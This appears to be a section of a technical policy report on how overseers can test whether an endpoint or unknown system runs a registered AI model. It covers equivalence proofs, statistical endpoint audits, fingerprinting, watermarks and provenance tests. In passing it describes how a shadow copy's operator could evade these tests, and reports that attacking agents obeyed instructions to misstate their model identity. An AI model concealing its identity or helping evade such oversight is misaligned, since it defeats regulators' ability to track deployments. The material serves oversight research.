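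Checking equivalence can be hard even when weights have few digits, as the weights AI developers store often do. Subset sum doesn't establish this, because it is hard only when the numbers have many digits, but a newer proof does. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that deciding equivalence is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers, and the networks used for its basic hardness result have only 0, ±1 and ±2 as weights. In such problems, a disagreement is easy to confirm once found, but there is no known fast way to establish that none exists. With one hidden layer, the problem becomes easy, provided the inputs can be any real numbers. In the subset-sum network, for instance, one could then include a fraction of a number and hit any target.

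In theory, equivalence is even harder to decide for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, a much stronger result than NP-hardness, for simplified transformers that accept or reject strings of any length. Even a small transformer of this kind can count so high that the shortest string it accepts is astronomically long. The result matters less for real models, which limit the length of their input.

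### Why comparison still works in practice

These results concern the worst case. For some pairs of networks, every fast method fails, but most pairs that an overseer meets may be much easier to compare. The overseer can also often settle for less than exact equivalence. If two deterministic systems disagreed on 1 per cent of inputs, they would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of agreeing on 300 random inputs. Three hundred matching answers are therefore good evidence that the systems disagree on less than 1 per cent of inputs, but almost no evidence about whether they disagree on one input in a billion.

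Small networks can be easy to copy almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues copied a network of about 100,000 parameters that they had trained on handwritten digits. The attack took roughly 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs matched the original's to within 2^−25, or about 0.00000003, on all inputs. The output of such a network follows straight lines joined at kinks, and the attack works out the weights from the kinks. The attacker must know the network's layout, be free to send any input and receive very precise numerical outputs, so the attack would not work on a chatbot that returns only text.

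Software that has both sets of weights can sometimes prove that two networks are approximately equivalent for every input in a region, without trying each one. VeryDiff, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, follows a range of inputs through both networks and calculates a limit on how far apart they could be at each layer. If the resulting limit is too loose, it splits the range in half and tries again. The tool was tested on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for reading handwritten digits, each paired with a version that had some of its weights pruned. Although the underlying problem is coNP-complete, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 collision-avoidance cases and 352 digit cases in the main comparison with other tools, and found disagreements in another 153 and 62, respectively.

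VeryDiff works best when the two sets of weights are similar, and its proofs for the digit networks cover only small variations on particular images. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies a similar approach to small circuits taken from transformers, using an automated solver to search a defined set of inputs for a disagreement. Its proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. All these networks are much smaller than a frontier language model.

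If the overseer has both weight files and nobody has altered either, it can establish identity much more simply by comparing them byte by byte. At a gigabyte a second, comparing two one-terabyte files takes about 17 minutes. The overseer could instead compare cryptographic hashes, short codes that in practice match only if the files do. If the files are identical, so are the models, and they compute the same function when run with the same software and settings. This doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because the difficult cases are pairs of networks with different weights.

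A mismatch is much less informative. Rounding one weight changes the file, and so does rescaling a neuron, even though rescaling doesn't change the behaviour. Software can match models despite some of these differences. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two implementations of the same model through their weights and the steps of their computation. One of the tested programs stores some of GPT-2's weights with rows and columns swapped. Emerge detects the swap from the values and then matches the two computations piece by piece.

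Zhan and colleagues designed Emerge to find programming errors, not to expose attempts to disguise a copy. It caught 10 of 13 known bugs, but it checks some of its matches by random testing rather than proof. If somebody has retrained a copy, the overseer needs evidence that it descends from the original, rather than evidence that the two are identical. To compare files, the overseer must also have found the second file and know that the machines actually run both.

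## Statistical tests of whether an endpoint serves a given model

An overseer often cannot compare weight files because it has found a service but not the machines behind it. It can still send prompts to the service's endpoint, the network address that accepts prompts and returns answers. If it has a trusted reference, such as published weights on its own computer or the developer's official service, it can compare the answers from both to test whether they come from the same model.

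Researchers developed tests of whether an endpoint serves a given model mostly to catch dishonest resellers. A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by answering with a cheaper one, and its customers see only the text it returns. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which the cheaper model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only some.

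An ordinary test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the endpoint and the reference give every answer with the same probability. The auditor computes from the answers a number that tends to be large if the hypothesis is false, and rejects the hypothesis if the number exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold so that the test rejects a true hypothesis only, say, 5 per cent of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

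### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues use a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Their preferred measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

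Here y and y′ are two independent answers from P, z and z′ are two from Q, and E means the average. For the colour-naming model from the previous section (50 per cent "red", 30 "blue", 20 "green") and the one that always answers "red", two answers from the first match 38 per cent of the time, two from the second always match, and one from each match half the time. The MMD is 0.38 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.38. If both were the first model, it would be 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.

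With a limited number of answers, the estimate is rarely exactly zero even when the models are the same. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the estimate, repeating this many times. If only 3 per cent of these shuffles give a value at least as large as the original estimate, the p-value is 0.03, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

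In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with compressed versions and with versions that watermark their text. The models continued short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The median power was 77.4 per cent, but power varied widely. The test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time, but an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8 per cent of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. It also had low power against half-precision versions, which store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

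They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Perplexity may not have swapped the model, though, because its answers varied less than the reference's, which a change in sampling settings could have caused.

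The Hamming kernel also misses differences in how words occur together, because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model outputs "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another generates each of the two words independently, with "red" and "blue" equally likely. Both produce "red" half the time in each position, so the MMD between them is zero, although half of the second model's outputs are mixed pairs such as "red blue", which the first never produces.

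### The rank-based uniformity test

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest operator might notice it and serve the real model during the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks the endpoint for only one answer per prompt, so the auditor can use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But the auditor needs the model's weights to generate many reference answers to every prompt (100 in the paper's experiments).

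The auditor gives each answer a score. At every step, the reference model lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the places that the answer's tokens take on these lists. A three-token answer whose tokens came 1st, 1st and 8th scores (0 + 0 + 2.08) / 3, or about 0.69. The auditor then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the m reference answers:

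r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of equal ones) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is as likely to land in one place as in any other, so over many prompts the values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n values, sorted from lowest to highest, depart from an even spread:

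ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

With four prompts, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of 0.02. The values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the endpoint's answers are consistently less likely than the reference model's own.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a substitute from none to all, and averaged their test's power over that range. A test that flagged substitutions at random 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, but 0.049, no better than chance, against the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

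On Hugging Face's commercial endpoint for a Mistral model, the MMD test rejected the model every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19 per cent of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and distorted the MMD test's Hamming comparison. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 per cent.

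### Honest differences and the composite null

Operators who run identical weights can still produce answers with different statistics, because they choose many settings themselves and often don't document them. The missing space is a small example of this general difficulty.

Temperature is the most familiar setting. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model that said "red" half the time says it about 66 per cent of the time (0.25 / 0.38). Operators may also exclude unlikely tokens, penalise words the model has already used, store the weights with fewer digits, or add a default system prompt. All of these changes can be legitimate, but an ordinary test with enough data will reject an endpoint that makes any of them.

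The null hypothesis therefore has to be composite, meaning that the endpoint's answers match those of the claimed model under at least one configuration on a list of legitimate ones. The auditor may reject it only if the answers are implausible under every configuration on the list. Gao and colleagues used a list of two, full precision and half precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed against both. A longer list protects more honest operators from being wrongly flagged, but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to escape detection. An overseer who can see an operator's logs and settings has to guess less about the configuration, and can re-run logged outputs to check them, as the section on declared data centres explains.

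Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, measured how much settings matter. Their method asks an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compares how often it picks each option with how often a reference does. The reference can be the developer's official service, so the method suits closed models. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced, and it was right about those models more than 99.5 per cent of the time when the settings matched.

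They then changed the settings but kept the same model. With large changes, such as a persona or a long stretch of irrelevant text before the question, the test rejected GPT-6 Sol in every audit. They classed other changes, such as neutral system prompts and shorter output limits, as minor, but some of these minor changes also caused frequent rejections for three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed at least 69 per cent of the time under every minor change. Miao and colleagues therefore describe the method as an audit of an endpoint's behaviour, not of its weights.

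*KBF* (2026), which builds fingerprints from the limits of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions it tried across 16 endpoints and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest controls. But with only 16 controls, this perfect result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a test built around a long list of legitimate configurations. It is designed to detect dilution, which is hard to detect from averages. If the always-red model answers one request in ten, the MMD in the colour example falls from 0.38 to 0.0038, and a slight change of temperature could easily hide a difference that small. But legitimate settings tend to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute adds a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model. Mei and colleagues correct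 for the general shift and then count the unusual answers.

The auditor first runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer of L tokens at temperature T, the score is

z(T) = Σ [ sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T) ] / √( Σ σₜ²(T) )

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would have expected at that point, σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal, and both sums run over the L tokens. The numerator is the excess surprisal, and dividing by the square root puts long and short answers on the same scale. If the colour model had to name four colours independently, the answer "green green green green" would score about 3.2.

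Next comes temperature alignment. The auditor doesn't know the operator's temperature, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to nearly zero. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3:

K = number of answers with z(T̂) > 3

T̂ is the chosen temperature. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and, for each one, finds the number of odd answers that honest audits exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. The threshold is the highest of these numbers. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200, so an eighth odd answer triggered the alarm.

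Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest commercial endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any of them was 6.9 per cent. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitutes into answers from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, the power was:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
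| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

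The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, and the three exceptions all involve the previous release of the claimed model. In the worst of these, power was zero, and it never rose above 0.07 even when the auditor sent 400 requests and the substitute answered a quarter of them. But the test detected the same release 69 per cent of the time when it came from another host. The difference presumably comes from how the hosts serve the model, so how an operator runs a substitute may affect detection as much as which substitute it picks.

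Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older tests to the same list of configurations, but these versions had no power against 10 per cent substitution in short answers. An audit with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes up to eight minutes on one chip, but like the rank test, it requires the model's weights.

The false-alarm figure also depends on which endpoints count as honest. The 26 endpoints exclude ten that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one endpoint with its own system prompt in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. When Mei and colleagues removed word penalties from the list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27 per cent of the time. Such a test needs a list of legitimate settings, so a regulator who adopted one would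 in effect be deciding how operators may run a model.

### The same model behind no declared name

All these tests check whether an endpoint serves a different model from the one declared. A laboratory's declared endpoint should therefore pass all of them if it serves the registered model faithfully, even if an undeclared shadow copy runs the same weights on a second cluster in another building.

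The tests become relevant to a shadow copy only when an overseer has found a second endpoint and suspects that it runs the registered model. (The next section covers identifying a system that comes with no name.) The overseer could then use the registered model as the reference, but the consequences of the two kinds of error would be reversed. Wrongly rejecting equality would lead the overseer to let a copy go, whereas it would lead a customer to accuse an honest reseller. An overseer who took "different" to mean "not a copy" would have cleared the endpoint with its own system prompt in 99 per cent of audits with long answers, even if it was running the weights it advertised.

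Someone running a shadow copy also has the opposite incentive to a dishonest reseller. The reseller has to make a cheap model look like an expensive one, which is difficult. The shadow copy's operator would prefer it to look different from the original, and an ordinary change of settings may be enough to achieve that.

A pass is also weak evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks an endpoint is equally likely to serve only the claimed model or to answer a tenth of its requests with the previous release. The overseer runs API-TAIL with short answers, where the power was 0.33 and the false-alarm rate at most 3.5 per cent. If the endpoint passes, the chance that it serves only the claimed model rises only from 50 to about 59 per cent, because most diluted endpoints would pass too. In the setting with zero power, a pass would give the overseer no evidence either way.

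### Reversing the null hypothesis

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give two reasons why an ordinary test cannot establish sameness. It may fail to reject simply because the auditor collected too little data. And with enough data it will reject almost any real pair, since no two real systems match perfectly. An equivalence test avoids both problems by starting from the opposite assumption:

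Null hypothesis: D(P, Q) ≥ d

Alternative: D(P, Q) < d

D is a measure of the distance between the two systems, and d is the largest distance that still counts as equivalent. The systems now count as different until the data show otherwise, and the 5 per cent error rate limits how often the auditor wrongly declares two systems equivalent. Drug researchers first used such tests to show that a cheaper medicine worked as well as an established one.

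The simplest version compares a single figure. Suppose a registered system refuses 90 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, a second system refuses 88 per cent, and the overseer has set d at 5 percentage points. The overseer runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +5 points or more and the other to rule out −5 or less. This amounts to checking whether a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −5 and +5. The verdict depends on the number of requests:

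| Requests to each system | Interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary test (5% level) | Equivalence test, d = 5 | Tightest margin supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.3 to 9.3 | No difference found | Equivalence not shown | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No difference found | Equivalent | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Difference found | Equivalent | 2.7 |

With 100 requests, the ordinary test detects no difference, but the data are compatible with a gap of 9 points. With 10,000, it detects a real difference that is too small to matter under the chosen margin. In a real example, four of the models tested on *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a 10-point margin.

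The last column follows *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a verdict based on a margin chosen beforehand. An overseer could publish that margin and let others judge whether it is tight enough.

Two systems can refuse equally often and differ in everything else, so a regulator may want to compare whole distributions of answers. Liu and Gandy do this with the square root of the MMD. Their more cautious method resamples each set of answers to estimate how much a sample of that size tends to differ from its source, and adds this allowance to the measured distance. If the total is below d, the auditor concludes that the systems are equivalent. For example, if the measured distance is 0.08, the allowance 0.09 and d 0.20, the total is 0.17 and the systems pass. With a quarter as many answers, the allowance would roughly double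 to 0.18, bringing the total to 0.26, and the test would be inconclusive.

Their other method relies on a normal approximation and needs less data, but it accepts equivalence too readily when the margin d is small, as a strict regulator would want it to be. Liu and Gandy tried both methods on simulated numbers and images of handwritten digits, so someone would still have to adapt them to text. The choice of kernel would matter, because with the Hamming kernel and enough data, the model that outputs "red red" or "blue blue" would pass as equivalent to the one that picks each word independently, however small the margin.

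### What the margin would mean for a regulator

Liu and Gandy can calculate the margin d from the data as the smallest at which an identical system would pass with a given probability, such as 80 per cent. This helps in planning a study but would make a poor legal standard, because an overseer who asked fewer questions would get a looser definition of sameness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixes its margin in advance at 5 points and repeats the analysis at 3 and 7 to see whether the conclusion holds. A regulator could do the same, but would have to explain what a 5-point margin represents.

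A useful d would be larger than the distance between two honest deployments of the same weights, and smaller than the distance to the nearest system that the rules must treat as different, such as a version without refusals. There may be no such value. In Gao and colleagues' audit, one company's Llama endpoint was as far from Meta's weights as a rival's model was, and API-TAIL could not distinguish one deployment of an older release from the newer model. A regulator could reduce the distance between honest deployments by requiring declared operators to use a fixed temperature, precision and system prompt during the test, but undeclared operators would not be under this supervision.

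A small average distance, like a small δ, can hide differences on the few dangerous prompts, so the regulator would need to choose the prompts by risk and probably set separate margins for separate abilities. Tighter margins require many more requests. If two systems both refuse 90 per cent of dangerous requests, an overseer needs about 620 requests to each for an 80 per cent chance of showing that their refusal rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 15,400 to show that they are within 1 point.

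The right margin d also depends on how a finding of equivalence will be used. If it will be used to apply the registered system's safety test results to another deployment, d should be small, because a mistake would put an untested system into use. If it will be used to bring an undeclared system under the registered model's licence, the regulator would want a larger d, because a small one would let an operator escape the rules by retraining the copy slightly. A larger d would also catch more unrelated models that behave similarly, so the regulator would need other evidence to tell them from copies.

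## Tracing an unknown system back to a registered model

A regulator with a list of registered models may come across a system that has no name, or a name that nobody can confirm. It could be a chatbot on an obscure website, the source of a stream of social media posts, or an AI agent that broke into a server. The regulator wants to know which registered model, if any, the system runs or is derived from.

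*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases by how much the investigator can see and do. In active fingerprinting, the investigator chooses the questions and reads the answers. In passive fingerprinting, the investigator can only observe answers to questions someone else asked. In the blind setting, which is the hardest, the investigator sees only the effects of what the model did, such as the commands an agent ran on its victim's machine.

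### Active fingerprinting

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced a tool that identifies the model behind a service from its answers to eight questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from any one model whatever its system prompt or temperature. The team chose the eight from about 50 candidates by searching for a set that worked well together. The most effective kinds are questions about who created the model and harmful requests, which work because models word their refusals differently.

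A model's answers about its own identity are unreliable. SOLAR and OpenChat, two open models, both identified themselves as OpenAI models. This error usually happens when developers train a model on another model's output. But a consistent wrong answer still helps to identify a model.

A small neural network converts the eight questions and answers into a signature, a list of 384 numbers. The team trained it on 42 models, each under 75 different configurations, so that signatures from the same model point in similar directions and those from different models don't. The investigator then looks for the closest signature in a database, using cosine similarity:

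cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If signatures had two numbers instead of 384, a suspect at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a model at (4, 3) and 0.6 to one at (5, 0), so the tool would match it to the first. Registering a new model only requires adding its signature to the database.

In tests with unfamiliar system prompts, this method was right 91 per cent of the time, and a version restricted to the 42 known models was right 95 per cent. Accuracy was 81 per cent for models that the network had not seen in training, as is usually the case with a new release.

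*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap on 12 models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions written for real services. LLMmap did much worse in this test, identifying the right model out of 27 candidates only 36.6 per cent of the time. Its fixed questions also look out of place in a specialised service, and a filter for off-topic requests flagged them in 133 of 144 cases.

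AdaptPrint, an alternative to LLMmap, questions the service about the subject it covers. It then gives each candidate model the first half of the service's answer and checks whether the candidate continues it in a similar way. It also compares answers to a follow-up question. AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6 per cent of the time and cost about 4 cents per service. The gap between the two methods narrowed with richer reference data and a shorter list of 12 candidates, when LLMmap was right 57.4 per cent of the time and AdaptPrint 87 per cent.

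Most services an investigator encounters will run none of the registered models, so the method must be able to report no match. AdaptPrint names a model only if the best candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unregistered models but also discards more correct matches. This could be a particular problem when a registry lists several versions of one model, since two versions may score almost equally well and the method would then report no match.

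### Text and traces alone

Pasquini and colleagues studied the blind setting with decoy servers designed to attract attacking agents. To obtain the fake credentials, an agent had to write a few short work records, which gave the defenders prose to analyse. Their classifier counts sequences of two to five characters and compares the counts with an average for each known model. It picked the right model out of 15 in 45 per cent of attacks on the first decoy and 54 per cent on the second, while guessing would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. When the type of attack was absent from the training data, accuracy on the first decoy fell to 36 per cent.

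The decoys also required each agent to name its model, and most agents did so truthfully at some point. When the researchers used the stated name where there was a plausible one, and the writing style otherwise, accuracy rose to between 90 and 92 per cent. But when they told agents running six of the models to give a false name, the agents obeyed in 92 per cent of runs. The combined method's accuracy on those six models fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while accuracy using writing style alone fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. Anyone hiding a copy would presumably give the same instruction, so the results for writing style are the better guide to what an investigator could achieve.

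### Marks that owners plant

The methods described so far rely on traits that a model acquires in ordinary training, which *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls intrinsic fingerprints. An owner can also plant an invasive fingerprint by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret question. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two such schemes. One uses eight random strings as questions and a ninth as the reply, and a model counts as marked if it gives that reply at least once. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

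A watermark is a statistical pattern spread through the text. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each token, then slightly favours one half. A 200-token text from any other source should contain about 100 favoured tokens. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance, so someone with the key who found that many could be fairly confident of where the text came from.

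Watermarks are of limited use once somebody has the weights. If the serving software adds the watermark, whoever holds the weights can generate text without it, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, but further training often destroys it. A watermark is therefore most useful against a thief or customer who doesn't know it is there. A developer that hides a copy of its own model knows about the watermark, and the regulator could look for it only if the developer had disclosed the key.

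### Tests of descent

A provenance test asks whether one model descends from another, even if somebody has trained it further. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts and record how often they choose the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / (number of prompts)

μ has no natural threshold, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The test therefore also compares the suspect with unrelated control models, and reports descent only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the supposed parent than with every control. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the registered model 42 per cent of the time and with the closest control 30 per cent. The sampling error on that gap is about 2 points, so a 12-point gap is strong evidence of a relationship.

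On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of all parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were correct. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Heavy retraining can hide a real relationship from the test. Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

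Their own test uses something that two developers are very unlikely to share by accident, the order in which a model saw its training examples. Models remember the examples they saw late in training slightly better than the early ones. Developers normally shuffle the examples, so an unrelated model has no reason to favour the late ones. The test statistic is a rank correlation:

ρ = correlation between log P(xᵢ) and tᵢ

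P(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to training example xᵢ, and tᵢ is the example's place in the registered model's training order. Even a tiny correlation between the two is convincing with enough examples. If ρ is 0.02 over 100,000 examples, an unrelated model would show a correlation at least that high by chance about once in 8 billion times.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of producing so strong a result. The test works best if the suspect service reveals its token probabilities, though an investigator can estimate them from its answers.

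The idea also works on text alone. One version checks whether the text shares more phrases with the late training data than with the early data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but someone must repeat the last part of the training run, perhaps 1 per cent of it, several times with the examples reshuffled, which would be expensive for a frontier model. Both versions require the developer's training records. A developer whose model was stolen would gladly supply them, but one with a hidden copy would not, so a regulator who wanted to use these methods against developers would have to collect the records when the model was registered.

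A model may have several ancestors, because developers fine-tune fine-tuned models and merge models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of models instead of a single parent. The set is designed to contain all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence.

An investigator who has seized the machine can also examine the weights. Li and colleagues describe a method called HuRef, which relies on quantities that stay stable through further training and don't change when the weights are rearranged. It could therefore match the system to a registered model even when a byte-by-byte comparison fails.

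Distilled models are harder to trace because they have their own weights and training order. They may share the original's habits, including the name it uses for itself, but names are poor evidence. Of the 15 models that Pasquini and colleagues tested, 13 at some point generated text identifying them as one particular old version of Claude, perhaps because that name is common in training data. Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns against Claude through account records, not by testing the finished models.

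### An audit of unofficial services

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models. To find these services, the team started with 2,113 papers with public code, all from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of the projects called a language model's API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs and followed up each new address until the search produced no more.

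This led to the 17 services and 187 papers mentioned earlier. Journals or peer-reviewed conferences had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three of the services, which made 24 endpoints. Eleven of them (45.83 per cent) failed identification, because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5 per cent) matched the right model but were more than 1.25 times as far from its reference signature as the official service was. The 11 failures were:

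| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |

Seven of the 11 matched another model from the same developer. In two of these cases, GPT-4o appeared to answer requests for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 appeared to answer requests for GPT-5-mini. The larger models cost more, so a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make these substitutions, and the two matches may be errors by the fingerprinting tool.

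Even the four matches to another developer's model, which look more serious, may be wrong about the substitute. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model with 9 billion parameters could hardly come so close; Qwen2.5-7B, which the team tested separately, solved 3 per cent of the problems. The endpoints may have been running a model that wasn't in the database, or GPT-5 with unusual settings, and matched GLM-4-9B only because it was the closest entry.

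Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and that a mismatch does not show that the operator meant to deceive anyone.

They also checked the tool on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the genuine ones in 3 per cent of trials and missed the substitutes in 5 per cent. At a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures probably reflect some real difference from the official service. But that rate comes from only three genuine endpoints, and AdaptPrint's results suggest that LLMmap makes more mistakes when a service has long instructions.

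Even when an overseer correctly traces a service to a registered model, the model's test results may not apply to that service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed identification on all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before answering.

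### Why matches fail

Many of the errors come from confusing closely related models. LLMmap identified Llama 3 70B only about 85 per cent of the time, mostly because it confused the model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. That confusion matters less to an overseer tracing descendants than to a customer who paid for one model and received the other. Confusing a registered model with its unregistered predecessor is more harmful, because the overseer could accuse someone who is running the older model lawfully. *API-TAIL* also struggled to tell a model from its previous release.

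Further training weakens intrinsic fingerprints too. Li and colleagues traced fine-tuned models to their parent in 8 of 12 trials, but the trials involved only two fine-tuned models, each at six sampling settings, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) adds evidence that a weaker model can imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

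Published error rates may also be too optimistic, because researchers often tune a method on the same kind of cases they use to test it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in each prompt. The fingerprint worked perfectly during development. On new cases, with its thresholds fixed in advance, it produced a usable measurement only half the time and detected only half of the related pairs it could measure.

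### What a flag is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when true copies are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 services, one of which runs an unauthorised copy of a registered model. A test that flags 95 per cent of true copies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other services would probably catch the copy, but it would also flag about 20 services that don't run one.

Expected true flags: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

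Expected false flags: 999 × 0.02 = 19.98

Share of flags that are right: 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) = 4.5 per cent, or about 1 in 22

A regulator who acted on every flag would accuse about 20 innocent operators for each copy found. The flags are still useful because they narrow the list from 1,000 services to about 21. A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance that a service flagged twice is a copy to about 69 per cent, if the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be, because both tests could wrongly flag a service that happens to resemble the registered model.

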